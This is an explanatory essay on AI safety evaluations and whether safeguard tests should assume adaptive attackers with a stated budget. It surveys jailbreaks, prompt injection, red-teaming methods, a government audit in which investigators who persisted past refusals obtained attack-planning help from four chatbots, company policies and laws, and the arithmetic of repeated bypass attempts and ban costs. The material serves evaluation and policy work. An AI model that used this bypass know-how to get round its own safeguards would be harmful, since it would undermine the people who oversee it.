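# Adaptive attackers in AI governance: should safety evaluations assume an adversary who pays to search for bypasses?

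## What fixed tests and adaptive attackers are

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards to keep the models from giving harmful help. A developer may train a model to refuse some requests, filter what users type and what the model writes back, monitor accounts for suspicious use, and ban the people responsible. Developers, government institutes and hired specialists then test these safeguards by attacking them. In a static test, they use a list of attacks fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that observes how a safeguard responds and changes the attack accordingly. Testing with a fixed list and testing with an adaptive attacker can give very different results for the same system, which matters when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

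Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to refuse all help with building a weapon (the numbers here are invented). One tester collects 500 prompts that got past earlier chatbots and sends each of them once. Five get through, so the tester reports a failure rate of 1%. A second tester spends an afternoon trying to get an answer to one forbidden question. After each refusal, she guesses what triggered it, rewrites the prompt and tries again, and on the fortieth try she gets a usable answer. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how the chatbot handles a known collection of attacks, and the tester can send the same 500 prompts after an update to see whether it made things worse. The second shows roughly how much effort a determined person needs to get one answer, which can't be worked out from the 1% failure rate.

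Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, ran something close to the second test in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they covertly asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT for help planning an attack. Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators kept trying and got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded the safeguards as working on all four platforms. But GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the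 plans, so the test does not show how much the platforms contributed.

Fixed lists let researchers compare defences on equal terms, which such an exercise can't do. The benchmark *AgentSecBench* (2026) measures defences for AI agents, models that read documents and operate software for a user, and it gives every defence the same task with the same planted attack. If one defence faced a stronger attack than another, the comparison would be meaningless. The benchmark's scores support only a narrow claim because, according to its description, it doesn't cover adaptive attackers who work over several turns. It is therefore misleading for a developer to present a score of this kind as a measure of resistance in general. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, complain that much published work does this with recycled prompts, which worked on some earlier model when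 they were published.

### The terms

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards stop a person who already has access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards deny that person access altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. An evaluator who measures only how often a model refuses therefore misses bans, identity checks and how quickly the developer fixes vulnerabilities.

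A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one can ask many questions with little further effort. Researchers differ on how strictly they define "universal". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a very strict definition, under which the method must turn any question into an input that draws the same answer an unrestricted model would give, and a person must be able to apply it with trivial effort. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's report that it found no universal jailbreak unless they know which definition it used.

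In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. A jailbreak differs in that the user is the attacker, working against the model's designer. Nasr and colleagues describe jailbreaks as mostly aimed at content that endangers the public, and injections at a particular person's data or accounts. Injection attackers may also get less feedback, since someone who plants text on a web page won't necessarily see what the agent did with it.

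A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find weaknesses. To know whom to imitate, it needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they want, know and can spend. Clymer and colleagues give an unusually specific one. Their attacker is a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who works alone and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

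Most tests report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, that succeed within a stated budget. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten harmful goals and succeeds once per goal, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between rates that do not measure the same thing. Measurement is also harder when successes are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers the statistics of rare events and distinguishes gaps in evidence that more data would close from gaps that would remain however long testing continued.

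### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

Capability tests measure what a model can do for a user when no safeguards stand in the way. Safeguard tests measure how well safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it, and the question of whether to assume an adaptive attacker, in the sense used here, arises only for these tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, lists the two kinds of test under separate practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI firms, writes in its guide to biological safety testing that evaluators carry out many capability tests before the developer adds mitigations, and run safeguard tests afterwards.

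The result of the first kind of test determines how much the second matters. If a model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon, its refusals matter little for that risk. Clymer and colleagues consider the opposite case, a model whose abilities would be dangerous without safeguards, so the whole argument for release depends on them.

Capability tests and safeguard tests are easy to confuse because the testers' effort changes the results of both. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability tests establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. A model that completes a task can certainly do it, but a failure may mean that the testers used the model badly. One model went from exploiting 5% of a class of software flaws to 71% once other researchers gave it better tools. Similarly, a successful bypass in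 a safeguard test proves that a weakness exists, while a failed search shows only that those testers didn't find one in the time they had.

### Adaptation, budget and access

People often use "adaptive" to mean "strong", which conflates three properties of an attacker: whether the attacker changes course in response to the safeguard, how many resources the attacker may use, and what the attacker knows or can reach. Nasr and colleagues deliberately combine these properties. Their adaptive attacker modifies the attack to counter a defence's design and also uses "considerable resources". They want to know whether a defence can fail at all, and state that they are not studying how hard it is to break. Combining the properties suits that purpose, but a regulator worried about a particular kind of criminal needs to consider each one separately.

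An attacker's budget doesn't determine whether it is adaptive. A student with a free account who spends an evening rewording a request is an adaptive attacker with few resources. A rich organisation is still a static attacker if it sends ten million stored prompts through thousands of accounts and keeps whatever gets through, without ever changing a word. Against a filter with a few odd gaps, the organisation may well do better than the student.

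Attackers can adapt in more than one way. The student adapts to replies, while a specialist who reads a description of the filter and builds an attack for it has adapted before sending anything. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses the second sense. Its adversary knows the defence it faces, and its results separately label the one defence that the researchers could not attack adaptively within their budget. Some automated searches fall between the student and the specialist, because they adjust to a model's answers but take no account of the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues consider these searches too weak a test, especially when they run on little computing power.

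Attackers have different levels of access to a model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the model's final output, one who also sees the numerical scores the model assigns to possible outputs, and one who has the complete model, including its parameters (weights). A person at a chat window belongs to the first group. Programming access lets an attacker automate attempts and sometimes see the scores. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private machines, where the developer's filters, monitoring and bans no longer apply. Barnett and Thiergart observe that these attackers are in essentially the same position as the evaluators.

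NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists attackers' knowledge separately from their capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Someone with only a chat window may have read a detailed account of how the safeguards work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends giving a red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and stating openly what the team lacks.

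Four of the attackers described so far differ on all three properties:

| Attacker | Adapts? | Budget | Access and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSecBench* | No | One planted instruction per task | Material that the agent reads |
| GAO investigators (MeriTalk) | Yes, after refusals | Under 12 hours per platform | The platforms as users meet them |
| Red team in Clymer and colleagues | Yes | Recorded in hours; resources at least equal to a novice's | Any input to the assistant, and information about its safeguards |
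| Nasr and colleagues | Yes, to the defence's design | Large computing resources, and a contest with over 500 people | From final output alone to the full model |

### Units for an attack budget

An attack budget is what an attacker may spend, and no single unit captures all of it.

Attempts are the easiest to count. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every technique within a category the same number of queries to the target model. This limit represents two real constraints, the fees for using the model and the risk that repeated suspicious queries will expose the attacker. Success rates per attempt are comparable only when the query budgets match. But a count of attempts omits the work behind each one. A single query may take ten seconds to type or days to prepare on the attacker's own machines. The number of attempts also varies enormously. Nasr and colleagues cite an automated method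 that takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to tune one short string of text.

Counting computation captures some of that hidden work. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares jailbreak strategies at equal computational effort, on the grounds that security depends on which attacks are feasible as well as which are possible. This works for automated attacks but leaves out human ingenuity. The omission is serious for language models because, according to Nasr and colleagues, human experts still routinely outperform automated attacks on them.

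Measuring an attack's cost in dollars allows a direct comparison with a given attacker's budget, such as the novice's $30,000. It also allows fees, hardware, wages and the black-market price of a jailbreak to be added together. But prices fall, and money doesn't immediately buy skill or trustworthy accomplices.

Expert hours measure skilled labour better than dollars do. Clymer and colleagues have each red-team member work through a set of harmful requests and plot the number fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. An hour of a specialist's work is not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's, and a published jailbreak can cut a beginner's search time to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep searching after release, and to look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets as users would.

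The number of accounts an attacker uses matters where the developer bans suspicious users and checks identities. But it doesn't measure the effort between one ban and the next, and it is irrelevant to someone with downloaded weights. Clymer and colleagues convert bans into time. Their main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells members when they would have lost one and adds hours to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to try.

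With everything expressed as time, they can connect the test to risk. Let a novice fulfil *Q* harmful requests a day on an unprotected model, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days, and let *E(r)* be the extra time that the safeguards cost over those *r* requests. The model then sets

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r/Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r/Q*),

where *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *p*<sub>post</sub> are the novice's chances of success without and with safeguards after a given number of days. In words, the novice reaches the same chance of success later. With invented numbers, 40 requests at four a day take ten days; if evasion adds 30, the chance that the novice would have had on day 10 arrives on day 40. How much protection this buys depends on how many novices would still be trying by then, which the researchers have to estimate from expert opinion. They call the whole construction a toy model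 with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that time is the only route by which the assistant affects risk, so a group that can afford to wait gets little deterrence from the same 30 days.

### Who chooses the attacker

A developer can nearly always name one attacker its safeguards resist and another they don't. The governance question is which attacker a developer must show it can resist, and who makes that decision.

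In the UK institute's scheme, the developer writes the requirement from its own policies, and the institute considers it valuable to name the threat actors and assumptions. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues also sets the level of acceptable risk. Under the American draft, developers should compare their red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor and make up any shortfall, for example by giving the team extra access. The draft also states that an organisation may be unable to simulate such an actor accurately. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not state agents, whose full abilities are classified. A rule that named the strongest attackers might therefore require a test that no evaluator could run convincingly.

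Most testing still takes place inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. The GAO exercise was an exception because public auditors chose the scenarios and decided how long to keep trying. OpenAI responded by asking where the details in the investigators' plans had come from.

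## What current frameworks and laws assume about the attacker

Anyone who writes a rule for testing safeguards must decide who the attacker is, what the attacker may spend, whether the tester has to adapt, and which result counts as a pass. The laws and company policies in force in late 2026 rarely specify more than one or two of these. They most often describe the attacker, usually when defining how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. They give much less detail on how hard the model's safeguards must be to break.

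### Laws

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act doesn't define adversarial testing, specify an adversary or set a number of hours or attempts. On a literal reading, a provider could send its model the 500 stored prompts from the earlier example, record the results and claim to have complied. A regulator could reply that this is no longer the state of the art, since researchers such as Nasr and colleagues already regard recycled prompts as a poor test, but the provider could dispute what the state of the art is.

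Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. That robustness would be hard to demonstrate with old prompts alone, but each signatory first decides for itself what "sufficiently" means. The Code is more exact about theft of model weights, where signatories must state which threat actors their security should stop, and about capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. Signatories have no comparable obligation to measure how much work a jailbreak takes.

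California's Senate Bill 53 lets large AI developers decide which attacker to test against. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text quoted by METR. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it uses, and how it uses third parties to assess those mitigations. Because developers must comply with what they write, they have an incentive to be vague. A promise of "robust safeguards" would leave a company far more room than a promise to withstand a novice with $30,000 and two weeks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

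The documents that companies write for these laws are sometimes separate from their best-known policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its Californian and European duties, and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles the Californian definitions in separate compliance documents. So a regulator can't necessarily enforce a promise in either company's main safety policy.

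### Developers' own policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) describes attackers in tiers that rise with the model's capabilities. At the lowest tier, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and its developer should argue convincingly that it does not significantly raise the odds of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". If a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons, the assumed attacker is a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. If a model could automate the work of whole research teams, the argument has to cover any user, including those backed by leading states.

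The standard for the lowest tier is that jailbreakers should find the safeguards "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". A red-teamer who gets one harmful answer on the fortieth try has therefore not shown that the safeguards fail, but a jailbreak that keeps working for weeks would probably show that they do. The standard resembles a work factor, the effort needed to break a protection, but the policy gives no figure in hours, attempts or dollars.

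These tiers are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them on its own. It separately lists what it plans to do regardless of competitors. For the lowest tier, it will keep filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" (models that screen what users type and what the chatbot writes), along with red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It expects to meet the industry recommendation too, but doesn't guarantee this because the landscape has "continually adaptive attackers". Anthropic therefore does assume an adaptive attacker, and its caution is reasonable because nobody can promise that a future search will fail. But its firmest commitment is only to at least match the robustness of its earlier filters, and that level of robustness will give less protection if attackers improve.

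Anthropic once set a fixed budget, though for capability tests. Its method included spending 1% of a model's compute on elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. In October 2024 it replaced such specifics with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", explaining that particular methods can become outdated. That reason is sensible, but the general requirement leaves the quality of a test to the people running it. According to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the company also admitted at the time that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk of underestimating its models to be low.

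The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required the safeguards on any generally available system to pass intensive red-teaming once the stricter tier of protection applied. In a May 2025 revision, Anthropic explained that this mattered so much for weapons risks because its main concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft of the weights. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy because it had come to find lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should address. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is adequate. Outside review is required only when a report covers an exceptionally capable model and is heavily redacted, or when the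 trust that helps oversee the company requests it.

One planned improvement in Anthropic's policy sets a concrete standard for testers. As part of its plans for models that could automate AI research, the company wants its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Unlike a fixed number of testing hours, this target rises as outside searchers improve.

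OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar attackers. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. When OpenAI measures capabilities, it tries to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", using a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework is less definite about how to test safeguards. An appendix lists possible methods, including automated and expert red-teaming that measures "success per resources". It suggests the same measure for creating accounts without detection, and also suggests timing how long it takes to patch a newly known jailbreak. Success per resources in effect measures safeguards against an attack budget. If expert red-teamers break one model in three hours and another in three weeks, it would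 show the difference, which a pass-or-fail result would not.

But OpenAI presents the list as illustrative. It commits instead to choosing, for each safeguard, how to measure it and how effective it must be. Staff compile the results in a Safeguards Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Company leadership makes the final decision, with or without the group, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders test the safeguards if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

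The 2025 version did drop one weak test. OpenAI had previously rerun its capability evaluations on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses the evaluation's questions gets a low score, even though nobody has tried to get around the refusals.

Both companies' standards also depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must not meaningfully raise overall risk, must publicly acknowledge the change, and must stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic separates its own plans from its industry recommendations because total risk depends on everyone's safeguards. This makes some sense because an attacker with access to an unprotected model gains little by breaking into a protected one. It also means that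 a safeguard may pass one year and fail another against the same attacker.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has fallen behind its models. It sets no safeguard standard for the "Critical" level, which is above High, and only requires the company to halt development until it has specified one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. An outsider cannot tell from the 2025 framework which attacker those safeguards should resist.

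Other companies' policies mostly describe attackers through capability thresholds. In the excerpts that METR collected, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors", Meta's policy refers to small cells of low or moderate skill, and the policy of G42, an Emirati company, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience. These are all people whom a model might help to build a weapon, but the descriptions don't establish whether they could get past its safeguards. Someone who knows little biology may be very good at jailbreaking, or may know where to buy a jailbreak.

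METR's list of nine elements that recur across twelve companies' policies has the same emphasis. Seven of the policies include full elicitation of capabilities, which is one of the elements. All twelve describe measures to prevent misuse, but none of the nine elements is devoted to testing those measures against an attacker.

xAI took a different approach and set a number. Under its framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A pass mark of this kind is clear and easy to check. It is also an average over a list, like the 1% in the earlier example, so a model could answer 24 of 500 forbidden questions and pass.

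### Government guidance and the UK's five steps

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) comes closer than these policies to specifying a realistic test. It advises developers to match the red team to a relevant threat actor, which ties the test's budget to that attacker without setting a figure that would go out of date. However, the developer still chooses the attacker, and the guidance is voluntary.

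The UK's AI Security Institute sets out a whole procedure, also voluntary, in five steps.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns its policies into claims that somebody can test. A usage rule that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Ideally the requirement also names the threat actors and the developer's assumptions.
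2. **Write a safeguards plan.** The developer lists the measures it will use, such as refusal training, identity checks and procedures for keeping both effective. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the scheme.
3. **Document the evidence.** This may come from red teams, from automated attacks or from static tests on existing datasets, and testers may examine all safeguards together or one component at a time. The institute considers it important that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
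4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that were strong enough at release may weaken as new jailbreaks appear, so the developer should test them again, using better methods as these develop.
5. **Decide whether this is enough.** The developer combines the evidence and the plan for retesting into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute recommends showing it to relevant third parties for criticism and publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

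The institute allows for adaptation in the third and fourth steps but doesn't require it in either. In the third, an adaptive red team is one of several kinds of evidence, and the blog post summarising the procedure does not rule out a case that relies on static tests. In the fourth, attackers' learning is a reason to retest later. Retesting is useful, but it can't replace a thorough test before release. A developer that ran a weak static test every month would promptly find out about jailbreaks others had published but might never discover an unpublished one.

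The procedure's main strength is its first step, in which the developer writes down what its safeguards must stop. If that is a novice working alone, a reviewer can check whether the red team was at least as capable as that novice. The reviewer has no standard for calling the test too weak if the requirement doesn't mention an attacker.

### Which texts require an adaptive test

The table compares the main texts on the four decisions.

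| Text | Attacker | Budget | Adaptation | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not named | None | "Adversarial testing", undefined | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer must name one for weight theft | None | Implied by "adversarial pressure" | "Sufficiently robust" |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer | None | Not mentioned | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
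| Anthropic | From small teams to state-backed users | One example, a team with millions of dollars | Red-teaming and bug bounties in its own plans | A strong argument, which its executives judge |
| OpenAI | Novices, terrorists, professional hackers | No figure; "success per resources" is an option | Optional | Risk "sufficiently minimized", as leadership decides |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | A relevant actor of the developer's choice | Matched to that actor | Recommended in effect | Left to the developer |
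| AI Security Institute | Naming one is "valuable" | None | One kind of evidence among several | A justification that the stated requirements hold |

None of these texts requires safeguards to withstand an adaptive attacker with a stated budget before release. The EU Code comes closest among the documents with legal weight, because a signatory would struggle to show robustness under adversarial pressure without testing for it. Anthropic's plans include adaptive testing, since bounty hunters who get a refusal try something else, but the company commits only to running red teams and bounties, not to achieving a particular result. The American draft in effect recommends an adaptive test, because a red team that matches a real attacker's time and skill would be unlikely to stop at the first refusal.

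Article 55, OpenAI's framework and the British procedure all permit adaptive tests, but under each of them a developer could argue that a static test was enough. California's law doesn't define the attacker, so its effect on testing depends on what companies choose to write. Google DeepMind's and Meta's capability thresholds describe a person the model might help, but don't specify how a red team should imitate that person.

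This leaves an outsider unable to tell from companies' reports whose model is harder to misuse. For example, two developers might both comply with every text in the table, while one reports that its safeguards held against forty hours of expert attack and the other reports a 99% refusal rate on a private list of prompts.

### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

The 2026 technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), addresses this problem. It makes seven recommendations under four principles. These are the authors' proposals rather than GovAI's, and they have not been formally peer reviewed.

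The first two recommendations concern comparison between companies. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. They would also report robustness in a standard form, including how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward. A jailbreak that makes the model's answers worse matters less than one that leaves its full ability intact, and a success rate alone does not show this difference.

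These recommendations need different kinds of test. A shared benchmark is static, so developers who know its contents can tune their filters to it. Ease of bypass depends on how much effort an attacker needs, which testers can find out only by searching for bypasses. The proposal asks for both, so each can make up for the other's weakness. It would work best if developers also reported who did the searching and for how long, because "hard to bypass" means little unless readers know how much effort went into the search.

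Under the third recommendation, developers would report on each major deployment rather than once per model. The same model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and looser ones on another company's platform, and an attacker will look for the weakest version.

The fourth and fifth cover how safeguards have to change. Developers would specify how their requirements tighten as a model gives more biological uplift within a single capability tier. Otherwise, in a system with a few broad levels, a model that barely crosses a threshold may face the same requirement as one that far exceeds it. Developers would also report how they reassess and update their safeguards when new findings emerge.

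The last two protect legitimate science. As models become more useful for research, developers would open trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers and add other oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions. An attacker may then find it easier to pass the vetting under false pretences than to defeat a filter, and a test that covers only the filter would miss that route.

The report acknowledges that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and leave out some protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Developers, meanwhile, rely on several layers of protection at once. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse at scale once a model is public.

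The GovAI proposal sketches composite "safeguard levels" that cover all of a deployment's safeguards together. Evaluators would answer questions about each part and combine the answers into a level, which would indicate whether the deployment is adequately protected against a given type of threat actor. In an invented example, a deployment might reach the level for lone novices but fall short of the level for an organised group. This would tie the pass mark to a type of attacker, which most of the texts in force fail to do. However, if a strong score for monitoring can offset a weak one for filters, a deployment may get a good level even though a patient attacker with clean accounts could bypass its safeguards. The proposal describes its recommendations as not yet a complete roadmap.

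### How far to trust the reported result

Even when a test is well specified, outsiders still have to decide whether to believe the company's account of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this separate problem. The levels rate how much confidence an audit justifies, based on how deep the auditors' access goes and how much they have to take on the company's word. They don't rate the strength of the attack, so auditors could confirm at a high level of assurance that a company ran a weak static test exactly as described.

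At AAL-1, which the proposal equates with the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

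Two of the proposal's other principles apply to tests of safeguards. The first is that auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of merely confirming the company's selection, which would let them insist on an adaptive red team where a developer had offered a benchmark. The second is that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For example, if auditors had accepted a model's safeguards on the assumption that no universal jailbreak was in circulation, their finding would lapse as soon as somebody published one.

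## The theoretical case for and against assuming adaptation

Laws and company policies seldom explain why they assume a particular kind of attacker. Cryptographers and computer security researchers have argued for decades about which attacker to assume. Some think a defender should always plan for an opponent who knows the system and keeps looking for a way in. Others reply that such opponents are rare, and that planning for them everywhere wastes money and makes systems harder to use.

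### The attacker who knows the design

Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its mechanism secret. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, a comparison of engineering fields, traces the preference for open security mechanisms to this principle. Designs leak because employees leave and users experiment, and a leaked design can't be replaced quickly. In cryptography the only secret is the key, a short string that its owner can change. Cryptographers measure a system's strength by its work factor, the effort needed to break it for an attacker who knows everything except the key. With a good cipher, they can estimate this effort from the number of possible keys.

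AI safeguards fit this picture only partly. Attackers can learn a lot about the design, since companies publish descriptions of their safeguards and every refusal reveals something about them. But a chatbot has no key that would keep it safe if everything else became public, and nobody can calculate its work factor on paper, so somebody has to measure it by trying to break in. Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden did this for an ordinary computer system in the 1990s, according to the *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance. They asked students to breach the system and recorded how long the breaches took. The times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have already worked.

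The order of moves also matters. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats attacks on image classifiers and similar systems as a game, and points out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first. An attack method that ignores the defence produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model to handle them. The defender can't do this in advance if the attacker builds the attack around the finished defence. Developers release safeguards before the public tries to get past them, which is why Nasr and colleagues titled their paper *The Attacker Moves Second*. A static test reverses this order, because the attacks exist before the safeguards and the developer can study them.

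A developer can respond to attacks after release. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues modelled a defender that reacts only to attacks it has observed, against an attacker that knows the defender's whole strategy. They found that reacting can work as well as the best advance planning, but one of their conditions is that no single attack is catastrophic. That condition is reasonable for spam written with a chatbot but not for help with a pathogen, where a patch after the first success may come too late.

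Developers also have an incentive to tune safeguards to a test they know. Gilmer and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. For years, image-classifier researchers had scored defences against alterations below a fixed size. The best defence for handwritten digits withstood every attack within that limit, but failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues made large, visible changes beyond it that left the digit readable.

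Doing well on a test is even easier with language models. Researchers often use one model to judge whether another's answers are harmful. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that a developer could install the same judge in its product and block every answer the judge flags. The product would then get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge misses many harmful answers. They also observe that any input might be an attack on a language model, so no list of attacks can cover more than a small fraction of the possibilities. This also makes a strong adaptive test hard to run, because testers can't search the possible inputs systematically.

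### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who is merely persistent already has an advantage that a per-attempt score hides. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each try independently has a probability *p* = 0.001 of bypassing the safeguards (this and the other numbers here are illustrative), the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000. A developer could truthfully report that its model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, even though a person who spent a weekend trying would have better than even odds of getting a harmful response.

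Tries cost money, and bans add to the cost. Let *c* be the cost of a try, *q* the probability that the developer bans the account after it, and *A* the cost of a replacement account. A success takes 1/*p* tries on average, so its expected cost is about

(*c* + *qA*)/*p*.

With *c* = $0.05, *q* = 0.01 and *A* = $20, this comes to $250. Without bans it would be $50, so bans account for four fifths of the attacker's expense, even though the developer bans only one try in a hundred. The developer could double the $250 by halving *p* or by raising the cost of a new account from $20 to $45. Testing only the model's answers measures *p*, so it would not detect the change in account cost.

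Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. Suppose the safeguards always fail on one forbidden question in 1,000 and never fail on the rest. The average success rate is again 0.001, but somebody who wants the answer to one particular question has a 0.1% chance however often they ask. Learning improves an attacker's chances. If the success probability starts at 0.001 and doubles after every 100 tries, the attacker has about a 78% chance of succeeding within 400 tries, against 33% for one who learns nothing. The developer learns as well, and a patch may reduce *p* to zero in the middle of a search. The cost formula also gives only the price of a first success, and a universal jailbreak makes later ones much cheaper.

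### What a failed search proves

A tester who finds no bypass can use the first formula to put an upper limit on the true success rate, *p*. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, so after *n* random tries without a success, the tester can state with 95% confidence that *p* is below about that value. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

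So an attacker who searches the same way would need at least *n*/3 tries on average, and the tester must make about three times as many tries as the number she wants to rule out. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has $30,000. At $0.25 a try, including the cost of bans, a single success would use up that budget on average if *p* were about 1 in 120,000. To show that *p* is this low, a tester would need about 360,000 failures in a row. At $0.05 a try with no bans, these would cost her $18,000, plus the cost of grading the answers.

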